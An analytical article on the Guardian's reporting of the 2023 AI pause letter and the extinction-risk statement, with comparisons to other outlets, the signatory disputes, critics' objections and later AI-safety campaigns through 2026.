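# The Guardian's coverage of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement

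## What the two statements said and who signed them

In spring 2023 two non-profit organisations published public appeals about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on large-scale risks from new technology since 2014, released an open letter at the end of March asking AI companies to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Thousands of people signed the pause letter, and several hundred signed the extinction statement, including the heads of the leading AI companies. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, covered both appeals and the dispute over them in news reports, editorials and signed columns.

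Both appeals came as AI companies were rushing to release products. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, and its rivals were hurrying to release their own. Some researchers had warned for years of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Others worked on present harms, the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, disinformation or surveillance. Specialists had long argued over how much attention each concern deserved, and in 2023 the argument reached the general press.

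### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but became public on 28 and 29 March. Its main request, in a text of roughly 600 words, was that all AI laboratories immediately pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". Training is the computation that produces a model, so the pause would have left existing products, including GPT-4, and almost all other AI research unaffected. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key companies. If the companies did not agree to one quickly, it said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

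The letter does not define "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (31 March 2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold, but did not propose a figure. It said the halt had to be joint because the few companies able to train such systems felt competitive pressure to continue, though the institute believed they would like to pause. A public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. The institute answered the objection that other countries would catch up during the pause by saying that six months was too short for that.

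The laboratories and independent experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, with outside experts to audit them, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In parallel, developers were to help governments with a longer programme:

- new regulators dedicated to AI, and a system of audits and certification;
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
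- watermarking, to help people tell real material from synthetic;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

The institute conceded in its FAQ that this would take longer than six months. It cited human cloning and human germline modification as precedents, two technologies on which society had "hit pause". It also cited scientists' voluntary halt to some recombinant-DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference set rules for them.

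The letter gives its reasons as four questions. Two are about machines flooding the public with propaganda and automating away jobs, which were both current worries in 2023. The other two ask whether people should build nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. In the FAQ, the institute called present harms "deeply concerning" and listed bias, misinformation and concentrated economic power among them, but by then several researchers whose work the letter cites had already objected to its priorities.

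### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later, left out nearly everything that people had argued about in the pause letter. It is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It contains no demands on companies and no policies for governments. It also contains no probability, date or account of how AI might kill everyone, so people could sign it whether they thought the danger was remote or close.

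Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had planned it that way. Roose (2023) reports in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about particular risks and remedies. Hendrycks said that a list of thirty possible interventions "dilutes the message". He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The centre's preamble gives much the same purpose, to show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

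The sentence does not mention present harms, but in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the Center for AI Safety said it was crucial to address the damage already being felt, and Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. That did not satisfy Meyer (2023), who worried more in the Fortune newsletter *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* about AI fraying society slowly, as social media had. Meyer also suspected that the lack of detail attracted the company heads because it made their technology sound mighty and left their future options open. The suspicion is reasonable but incomplete. Roose reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation and backed government licences for makers of the largest models. But a later licence would burden a company much less than stopping its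 next training run, which only the pause letter asked for.

### Who signed which

The table gives the best-known names, with the posts they held in 2023.

| Signatory | Post | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Yes | Yes |
| Max Tegmark | Professor, MIT; president of the Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes |
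| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype | Yes | Yes |
| Emad Mostaque | Chief executive, Stability AI | Yes | Yes |
| Connor Leahy | Chief executive, Conjecture | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive, Tesla | Yes | No |
| Steve Wozniak | Co-founder of Apple | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Daniela Amodei | President, Anthropic | No | Yes |
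| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto | No | Yes |

Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter, and the institute's staff consulted both while drafting it. Many headlines led with Musk's name, but Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in the drafting (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Musk Foundation was, however, a major donor to the institute.

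The clearest difference between the two lists of signatories is that leaders of several big laboratories signed the second. Roose noted that few people from the big laboratories had signed in March. In May, chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". This objection was to the proposed pause and did not dispute the letter's concerns about AI.

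Hinton was still working at Google when the pause letter came out in March, and he held back from criticising any company until he had left. Fortune (2023) reported on 1 May, as he was leaving, that he had not signed the letter but thought companies should not scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it, which is close to what the letter asked for.

The extinction-risk statement drew signatures from people on both sides of the dispute over the pause letter. The list that the Center for AI Safety was showing on 31 May included Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute. It also included Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, one of the researchers who had objected in March to the pause letter's use of their work.

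The pause letter stayed open for signature, so its total kept rising. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and Reuters more than 1,800 by 31 March, after the institute had dealt with some false signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the total at more than 30,000 by 21 September, and the counter on the letter's own page later stood at 31,810. The extinction statement had more than 350 signatories on the day of its release, each of whom the centre had verified by email or personal contact. The smaller number did not indicate weaker support, because the institute had invited the public to sign, while the centre had gathered experts and public figures.

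### Why the experts signed the pause letter

A signature shows that a person was willing to stand behind a text, but not that they agreed with all of it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, asked some of the early signatories what they had meant for *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses they could find and nearly every early signatory from MIT, sending 143 emails in all. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 of them in interviews.

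Almost none had much hope of an actual pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn of. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed to draw attention to the issue. Some hoped to give companies an excuse for caution, others to alert regulators or the public. Their own worries were about disinformation, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few firms. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the exceptions. He argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humankind was reason enough not to build anything stronger than GPT-4.

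The sample is small and self-selected. About a quarter of those approached replied, MIT is over-represented, and nobody who had refused to sign took part. The study therefore cannot establish what share of the signatories feared extinction, but it is good evidence that many of the early expert signers did not, and that a news report describing them all as prophets of doom would have been wrong. Struckman and Kupiec also put the letter's total at over 50,000 signatures, well above the institute's later figures.

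Bengio gave a similar account in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He called the hope of persuading the companies slim and said that the near danger lay in what people might do with such tools. He distanced himself from longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and wrote that harm to people alive today was much more tangible. But at least some signers who worried about near-term harm also worried about extinction. Bengio signed the extinction statement two months after the pause letter, and so did Andrew Barto and Phillip Isola, who had talked about propaganda and weapons in their interviews with the students.

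As some had predicted, there was no pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found that work on advanced AI was still advancing rapidly in September, though the public had grown more uneasy. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that month that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies either.

### News, columns and editorials in a British newspaper

The Guardian's *Editorial Code of Practice Guidelines* (2026) include the British newspaper industry's long-standing rule that a publication may editorialise and campaign but must distinguish clearly between "comment, conjecture and fact". A news report relates events and attributes opinions to the people who hold them, so the paper's own judgement shows mainly in the headline and in the choice of whom to quote. A signed column gives the opinion of its author, often an outsider, and commits nobody else. An editorial, or leader,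 is unsigned and gives the newspaper's opinion; the Guardian heads its own "The Guardian view". Martin Kettle, who wrote leaders for the paper, described them to its readers' editor, who deals with complaints, as "the voice of the paper and its editor". In another column the readers' editor cautioned that an editorial is not necessarily a collective view, so readers cannot infer from it what the newsroom as a whole believes.

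At the time of the two appeals, the Guardian shared a website with the Observer, its Sunday sister paper, so articles commissioned by the Observer's editors could appear under the Guardian's web address. The Guardian Media Group had bought the Observer in 1993, and the paper kept its editorial independence, according to the Guardian's own *History of the Observer*. The group did not sell it until December 2024, when Tortoise Media bought it, according to ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*. Observer editorials gave the Observer's opinion, and the Guardian's leader writers had no part in them.

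## The news reports and whom they quoted

Alex Hern, a technology journalist, reported on the pause letter for the Guardian in *Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI* (2023), published on 29 March as news of the letter was spreading. Other outlets also named Musk in their headlines that day, including Axios in *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) and The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, in Fitzgerald's *Elon Musk joins tech leaders in call for pause* (2023). The word "joins" was accurate, because Musk signed the letter but did not help draft it.

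Hern named four signatories. He introduced three entrepreneurs, Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Steve Wozniak of Apple, as "major AI players". The fourth was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Hern also mentioned unnamed engineers from Amazon, DeepMind, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He did not mention Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell, two of the most eminent AI researchers on the list, though Fitzgerald named Russell on the same day.

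Hern identified Musk only as a co-founder of OpenAI. The BBC also reported that Musk had resigned from OpenAI's board some years earlier and had since criticised the company's direction, and that Tesla's driving functions use AI. A Guardian reader who didn't know this could have thought Musk was an insider asking his own company to slow down.

Hern quoted the letter's complaint about an "out-of-control race", its call for governments to step in if the laboratories would not pause, and its assurance that AI development in general could go on. He omitted all four questions in which the letter gives its reasons. Readers therefore learned what the signatories wanted but little of what they feared, beyond the unspecified "dangers" of systems such as GPT-4, and the report did not spread fear of extinction.

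Hern called the Future of Life Institute a "longtermist" thinktank, in quotation marks, and did not explain the term. Readers who knew about the dispute over longtermism would have seen it as a hint about the organiser's priorities. Most readers in March 2023 were probably unaware of that dispute, so the label would have meant nothing to them. It also described the organiser better than the signatories, some of whom, like Bengio, did not share that outlook.

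### The letter and the UK white paper

Of the report's roughly 680 words, about 300 cover the letter and 115 cover GPT-4's abilities. The last 260 or so cover a white paper (a statement of policy plans) on AI regulation, which the British government had published that day. Hern wrote that the call for strict regulation stood "in stark contrast" to the white paper, which created no new powers and offered existing regulators five principles for thinking about AI.

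The three people Hern quoted on the day's events all spoke about the white paper. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, defended it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said it had "significant gaps". Lucy Powell, speaking for the Labour opposition, accused the government of "letting down their side of the bargain".

Nobody in the report criticised or defended the letter. The report presents the letter's case through passages from the letter and a February post by Sam Altman that the letter cites. Altman's post said that a limit on the growth of computing power might become important "at some point".

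Birtwistle and Powell's complaints still helped the letter because, coming after it, they read like support. In the words Hern quoted, neither of them mentioned the letter. Both wanted faster rules for products already coming into daily use, such as search engines, office software and chatbots, but the pause would have left existing products alone.

Timing may explain some of this, since the letter was very new and its critics needed a day or two to respond. Several researchers then did, and Kari Paul reported their objections in the Guardian. But Hern could have told readers whether OpenAI had replied. The BBC said that it had asked OpenAI whether it backed the call, and that the company had not commented publicly.

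### From "backers" to "experts"

The Guardian changed Hern's report about four hours after it first appeared. News Sniffer, a website that stores successive versions of news articles, kept both. The new version had the same headline but a different subheading. The original subheading listed Wozniak and engineers from "DeepMind, Meta, Miscrosoft [sic], Google and Amazon", and ended with a statement that the UK government "shuns regulation". The new one replaced the names and the mention of the government with "more than 1,000 artificial intelligence experts" urging a delay until the world could be confident that "effects will be positive and risks manageable".

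The Guardian gave no reason for the change, but perhaps somebody noticed the misspelling "Miscrosoft". The edits further down look like routine tidying. An editor put the companies in alphabetical order, broke up long paragraphs and changed the description of the Ada Lovelace Institute from "thinktank" to "research institute". The Guardian still described the Future of Life Institute as a "longtermist" thinktank and added no critic of the letter.

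The new subheading was better in that it dropped "shuns regulation", a debatable verdict on government policy, since the white paper did give existing regulators a role. But it turned the letter's demand for a pause of at least six months into a delay with no stated length, because the editor had drawn on a different sentence of the letter, about when anyone should develop powerful AI systems. The editor also trimmed that sentence while keeping the quotation marks.

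The larger change was to the description of the signatories. In the opening sentence of both versions, Hern wrote that more than 1,000 "artificial intelligence experts, researchers and backers" had joined the call. "Backers" could mean people who invest in AI or people who support the letter, and either meaning allows for signatories with no technical knowledge. The new subheading kept the number but dropped the researchers and backers, describing all the signatories as experts. The paper's April editorial also called them experts.

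The figures do not support the claim that more than 1,000 AI experts signed. Fortune counted just over 1,100 names on 29 March, so roughly nine in ten signatories would have had to be AI experts, and some of the early signatures turned out to be false. The institute had also invited the public to sign. Axios listed Andrew Yang, a 2020 US presidential candidate, among the names, and the Guardian itself later mentioned the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Wozniak, whose name had just disappeared from the subheading, is famous for building personal computers, not for work on AI.

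The phrase "AI experts" implies that the letter's signatories had specialist knowledge of AI, which was untrue for an unknown share of them. A historian or a politician is still entitled to a view on whether society should slow a technology down, and the letter's questions about jobs and civilisation are not purely technical.

How much harm the phrase did depends on how people read the news. The article's first sentence gave the fuller description, but people who read only headlines and subheadings missed it. Some readers never saw the new subheading, because a blog that republished the opening of *Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI* (2023) kept the original one, including the misspelling "Miscrosoft".

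### A signatory on the extinction statement

*Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (Abdul, 2023) reported the Center for AI Safety's statement on 30 May. The headline used "experts" again, but the subheading referred to "hundreds of tech leaders" and the text to "tech executives and academics", which describes the list of signatories more exactly. "Experts" was also easier to defend this time, because the centre had not opened its list to the public.

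Abdul quoted the sentence in full and listed Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. Abdul also wrote that the British prime minister's office had acknowledged existential risk for the first time the week before, two months after publishing a white paper that industry figures already considered out of date.

Apart from two words from Hinton, Abdul quoted only one individual, Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford and co-founder of the company Mind Foundry, who had signed the statement. Osborne thought it could have the most impact of any such appeal because of its range of signatories and its focus on existential risk. He called it "remarkable" that so many had signed, and took this as a sign that people working in AI increasingly saw existential risks as a real concern.

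Osborne also argued that because people do not understand AI very well, it might come to act as a competing organism, "a sort of invasive species that we've designed", with devastating consequences for human survival. He worried too that AI would worsen existing dangers, such as engineered pandemics and arms races. His comments gave readers some idea of how AI might threaten humanity, which the statement itself does not. But he was the only person in the report who assessed the statement's importance, and he was not a detached judge because he had signed it.

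The report also uses the word "existential" loosely. Abdul wrote of "existential fears" that AI could affect job markets, harm the health of millions and weaponise disinformation, discrimination and impersonation. Those are serious harms, and some were already happening, but none is an existential risk in the usual sense. A reader could conclude that the signatories were warning about unemployment and fake news. A sceptic would probably have separated the two kinds of danger, since many sceptics' main complaint was that existential risk drew attention away from other harms.

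The BBC's readers did meet sceptics. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* has a headline at least as alarming as the Guardian's, but directly after quoting the statement it reports that others consider the fears "overblown". Three named people then argue against the statement's emphasis:

- Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, had tweeted that AI researchers mostly reacted to "these prophecies of doom" by "face palming".
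- Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that current AI was nowhere near capable enough for such disasters and that the talk had distracted attention from near-term harms.
- Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI worried more about biased automated decisions, misinformation, and the wealth that a few companies had drawn from other people's writing, art and music.

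In reply, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told the BBC that people should not set present and future risks against each other, because work on some of today's problems could help with tomorrow's. The BBC also described four of the centre's disaster scenarios, including AI-designed chemical weapons and gradual dependence on machines. Its readers therefore got a fuller account of the case for worry, as well as the case against it.

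### One day's story and a paper's balance

The comparison is a little unfair to Abdul, who may have had less time. The BBC's article includes the prime minister's response to the warning, so the BBC was still working on it after the news broke. But the BBC quoted two of its three sceptics without new interviews, taking LeCun's words from a tweet and Narayanan's from an earlier conversation with the BBC. A reporter on a short deadline could have used similar material, or at least added that some prominent researchers disagreed.

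The omission was an avoidable fault in the report, but it does not show that the Guardian was hiding the dispute. On the same day, the Guardian published a column by Samantha Floreani, a digital rights activist, who dismissed talk of existential threat as a diversion from harms that AI was already causing. Paul's report on the researchers who objected to the pause letter had appeared weeks before. Regular readers that spring would have known that the experts disagreed.

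The column only partly makes up for what Abdul left out. Its readers learned that an activist disagreed with the warning, while readers of the BBC's report learned that one of the most decorated researchers in the field did. Also, many people reach a news article through a search engine or a shared link and read nothing else from the paper that day.

Finding out whether such omissions were a habit would require counting them across a large number of Guardian reports. The nearest thing to that is a study of the press in general. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, including the Guardian. The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, a period that just includes both appeals. The researchers used a language-analysis program to label each sentence about AI by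 the kinds of situation its words evoke, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic, and compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after.

The average number of articles a month rose from 132 before ChatGPT to 842 afterwards. Warnings tripled as a share of labels, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two annotators also read 400 sentences that contained such a label, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and roughly two-thirds of the later ones. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats about doubled, to between 28% and 30.5%, depending on the annotator. Ryazanov and colleagues also found more statements by named or official speakers and more mentions of executives and political leaders.

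Both reports closely fit that pattern. Hern refers to unspecified "dangers", Abdul opens by saying that a group of experts "have warned" the world, and both mention chief executives. The two Guardian articles therefore look typical of coverage at the time. But the study combines the results from its 18 sites, so the Guardian could have been more or less alarmist than average. The researchers also didn't measure how often an article with a warning quoted someone who doubted it, which is what matters for Abdul's report.

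### Later campaigns, 2023 to 2026

Six months after the pause letter, the Guardian interviewed its organiser, Max Tegmark. No company had stopped. Tegmark said many corporate leaders had privately told him they wanted a pause, but competition had trapped them in a "race to the bottom" and none could pause alone. He still considered the letter a success. He said it had made open worry about AI "socially acceptable" and that a political awakening had followed, with hearings in the US Senate and a British summit on AI safety planned for November.

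He still wanted a pause, and argued that one would follow if governments agreed on safety standards, because companies would have to stop until their models met them. He also asked governments to act on powerful models that anyone can download and adapt, shortly after Meta had released one called Llama 2.

The article quotes almost no one but Tegmark, as is normal for an interview, so nobody tested his claim about the letter's influence. The claim calls for some caution, because Ryazanov and colleagues date the surge in coverage to the end of November 2022, four months before the letter came out. Politicians would probably have taken up the subject anyway because of ChatGPT. But the letter may well have made it easier for them to talk about the most extreme risks, which is closer to what Tegmark claimed.

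Hern's report left out all four of the letter's questions. The Guardian's September interview quoted two of them, on nonhuman minds that might replace people and on loss of control of civilisation, but omitted the two on more immediate worries, propaganda and jobs. The article does say that fears about AI range from deepfakes and disinformation to existential risk, but a reader who first learned of the letter there would have thought it was only about existential risk.

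A second Guardian report on Tegmark, in October 2023, repeated the phrase "race to the bottom". *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'*, a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, quotes the report's claim that "thousands of tech industry figures" had signed an open letter published in April. The letter came out in March, and members of the public had signed it too.

Two years later the Future of Life Institute organised another appeal, and the headline again named celebrities. The Guardian's *Harry and Meghan Join AI Pioneers in Call for Ban* (2025) reported a statement that went much further than the pause letter. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities at all cognitive tasks) until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such systems safely.

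The 2025 report identifies its signatories more carefully. Besides the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, it names Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the broadcaster Stephen Fry. It describes nearly all of them, so readers can see who knows about AI and who does not. It describes the Future of Life Institute, which Hern had called "longtermist", only as a "US-based AI safety group".

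The Guardian also reported that some experts thought talk of superintelligence reflected companies' competitive positioning more than any approaching technical breakthrough. That is more scepticism than Abdul's readers got, but the newspaper did not name the experts, and its next sentence returned to the institute's warnings. It then cited an American opinion poll released by the institute, in which about three-quarters of respondents wanted robust regulation of advanced AI and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. It named the institute as the source but included no outside view of the poll.

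In a post on his website on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had signed the extinction statement, called on companies to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) noted that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic a few days earlier and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Three days later the Guardian covered a San Francisco conference at which Amodei repeated the call. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the report at length. Amodei proposed first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Anthropic had already committed to do. Common safety standards among democratic countries would come next, and eventually wider international coordination. The Guardian reported that Musk and Altman had also called for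 a slowdown, and quoted Altman saying the public was "right to be afraid".

This time the story included the opposition from the start. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI runs on, told the same conference that companies should "run as fast as you can". He saw no need for new regulations and said that developers could hold a product back until they knew it was safe. The Guardian also reported that President Donald Trump had called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and had said that a slowdown would only benefit China. Both men objected to slowing down, whereas LeCun and Narayanan had objected in 2023 that the disasters themselves were far-fetched. Slashdot had to turn to LeCun's own posts for his objection.

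## How the Guardian reported the AI-ethics researchers' objections

The Guardian's first report on the pause letter quoted no critics, but its second, on 1 April 2023, was mostly about them. Most of these critics were AI-ethics researchers, who study AI's present harms and the power of the companies behind it. The byline was "Kari Paul and agencies". All the quotations from the critics and from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had appeared in a Reuters story the day before, and Paul credits the agency in the text.

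| Material | Reuters, 31 March | The Guardian, 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret Mitchell on the letter's threshold and priorities | Yes | Yes |
| Emily Bender's word "unhinged" | Yes | Yes |
| Shiri Dori-Hacohen on risks from AI below human level | Yes | Yes |
| Tegmark on what a citation means | Yes | Yes |
| Tegmark's denial that the letter was aimed at one company | Yes | No |
| Dan Hendrycks's defence of the letter | Yes | No |
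| The letter's warning about "propaganda and untruth" | Yes | No |
| Dori-Hacohen's criticism of Musk over Twitter | Yes | No |
| The letter's plan for shared safety protocols | No | Yes |
| False signatures | No | Yes |

Paul's main addition to the Reuters report was the news about false signatures. Two of her cuts weakened the letter's side. One removed Hendrycks, whom the letter also cited. He had told Reuters that he stood by the letter's contents because it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. Without him, Guardian readers heard only from cited researchers who objected. The other cut removed the sentence about propaganda, which was the only place where Reuters showed the letter's concern about a present harm. Guardian readers needed that sentence to judge the accusation, which Paul reported, that the institute put imagined apocalypses ahead of present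 harms.

Paul was more careful than Reuters about the institute's funding. He wrote only that it had received money from the Musk Foundation. An early version of the Reuters story said that the foundation "primarily funded" the institute, which Reuters later corrected to "a major donor".

She also wrote that more than 1,800 signatories had called for a pause "on 22 March". The letter carried that date but was not yet public then, and the count came nine days later. Reuters had distinguished between the two dates. The error is small, but Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which names the Guardian as a source, reported that the institute had published the letter on the 22nd.

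### What each critic objected to

Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and had overseen ethical AI research at Google. She said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". This was a fair criticism of the drafting, because even the institute's FAQ set no limit, and a company that wanted to comply would have had to guess.

Her larger complaint was about priorities. She said the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. She added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Neither Reuters nor the Guardian explained how the supporters would benefit. Asia Business Daily took her to mean that Musk's foundation would benefit from a pause, but she may equally have meant that fear of distant dangers helps the people who fund and do work on them.

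"Ignoring" was too strong, because two of the letter's four questions concern propaganda and jobs. But the letter does not mention racist or sexist bias, the example of a present harm in both news reports.

Paul wrote one sentence about Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, reporting that they had criticised the letter on Twitter and that Bender had called some of its claims "unhinged". Paul did not specify which claims. Bender meant the questions about automating all jobs, building nonhuman minds and losing control of civilisation, which she thought helped AI companies sell their products. She was glad the letter asked about propaganda, and she agreed with its calls for watermarking and legal liability, provided the liability fell on people and corporations.

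Dori-Hacohen raised a different objection, telling Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", meaning climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. Her claim draws on *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022). They use "risk factor" to mean something that may not destroy humanity itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push governments to use or develop weapons of mass destruction.

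Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that existing AI could work in the same way. If governments believe they are in an AI arms race, they may cooperate less, skimp on safety and invest in autonomous weapons, and the chance of armed conflict may rise. These routes to disaster "do not presuppose hypothetical future AI capabilities". The two researchers presented this as a hypothesis with plausible causal paths and did not estimate how much AI adds to the danger. They also accepted that some risks from human-level AI were valid and deserved attention.

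Dori-Hacohen took existential risk seriously but disagreed about where it came from. In the version of the story that quotes the critics' joint statement, she told Reuters that she agreed with some points in the letter. In May she signed the extinction statement. The Guardian's report placed her beside people who thought the whole subject was a fantasy, and few readers would have noticed that their views differed.

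### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Mitchell, Gebru and Bender had written one of the twelve works in the letter's first footnote, together with Angelina McMillan-Major. The Guardian called it "well-known" but did not say what was in it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models, systems trained to predict words from the words around them, had grown too big. They described several costs of size:

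- Energy: they cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.
- Data: text collected from the internet over-represents some groups. The training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men.
- Documentation: developers were gathering more text than anyone could check or describe, so nobody could trace the biases in it.
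- Misplaced trust: people read meaning into fluent text even when no person stands behind it.

The paper's title comes from the last point. Bender and colleagues described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. They warned that readers of such text would absorb stereotypes and that extremists could use it to fill message boards with fake supporters. They also cited a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". They recommended that developers plan before building and collect only as much data as they could document.

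The letter cites this paper for the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". Bender and colleagues had argued that the language models of 2021 understood nothing, and that the danger lay partly in people believing they did. They had not written about systems with human-competitive intelligence.

The four authors published a joint statement on 31 March. In the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had raised in 2021, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In a longer extract reposted by Axbom (2023), they objected that language inflating what the systems can do makes people trust the output of products such as ChatGPT. They wrote that it also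 shifts responsibility: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." According to the summary on *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

The authors were also dismayed by the "positive media coverage" of the letter. The Guardian's first report, which included no critics, was arguably an example. Paul's report does not mention the joint statement, possibly because she worked from a Reuters version that lacked it. Reuters published one version with the tweets and another with the statement. Guardian readers therefore saw one insult from Bender instead of an argument.

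Tegmark replied that by citing a paper, the institute claimed only that its authors were "endorsing that sentence", not that they endorsed the letter or that the institute endorsed everything they thought. This is a reasonable account of citation, but the letter's use of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper fails even by that standard, because its authors rejected the idea of human-competitive intelligence on which the sentence depends. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's case is less clear. If weak AI can make a catastrophe more likely, stronger AI plausibly can too, but they wrote their paper to direct attention to weak AI. Tegmark added that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

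### The false signatures

Paul reported that the letter at first had no procedure for verifying signatures and listed people who had not signed it. Her examples were Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. She also wrote that some real signatories had withdrawn, but did not name them.

The Future of Life Institute blamed the fake signatures on a leak. It said somebody had shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo, and people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before the institute was ready to publish widely. Gorrell, writing for the technology site Pirate Wires, found Sam Altman and Bill Gates near the top of the list before the embargo ended. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told him that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened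 its checks. Altman's name appeared again after publication, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. The institute then stopped displaying new names so that its checks could catch up, and said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list.

Paul's explanation, the missing checks, was the better one, because the leak explains how pranksters found the form early but not why names entered on a form open to anyone went onto the list unchecked. The affair mattered to newspapers because they were using the length and fame of the list as evidence of expert opinion, but it has no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

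### Whittaker's challenge to the signatories

On 11 June the Guardian's website published an interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. The Observer may have commissioned it, because it appeared on a Sunday. Whittaker had run a research group at Google on the social effects of AI and helped organise staff protests there before leaving in 2019. Most of the interview is about Google, regulation and a British online safety bill, but two answers concern the AI warnings.

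The interviewer asked Whittaker to compare how Gebru's and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings had been received. She said that heeding Gebru would force companies to change their business and structure, whereas to heed Hinton, "you sit around a table at Davos and feel scared". She argued that Hinton's warnings were convenient for the companies because they placed the danger in the far future and left the status quo alone.

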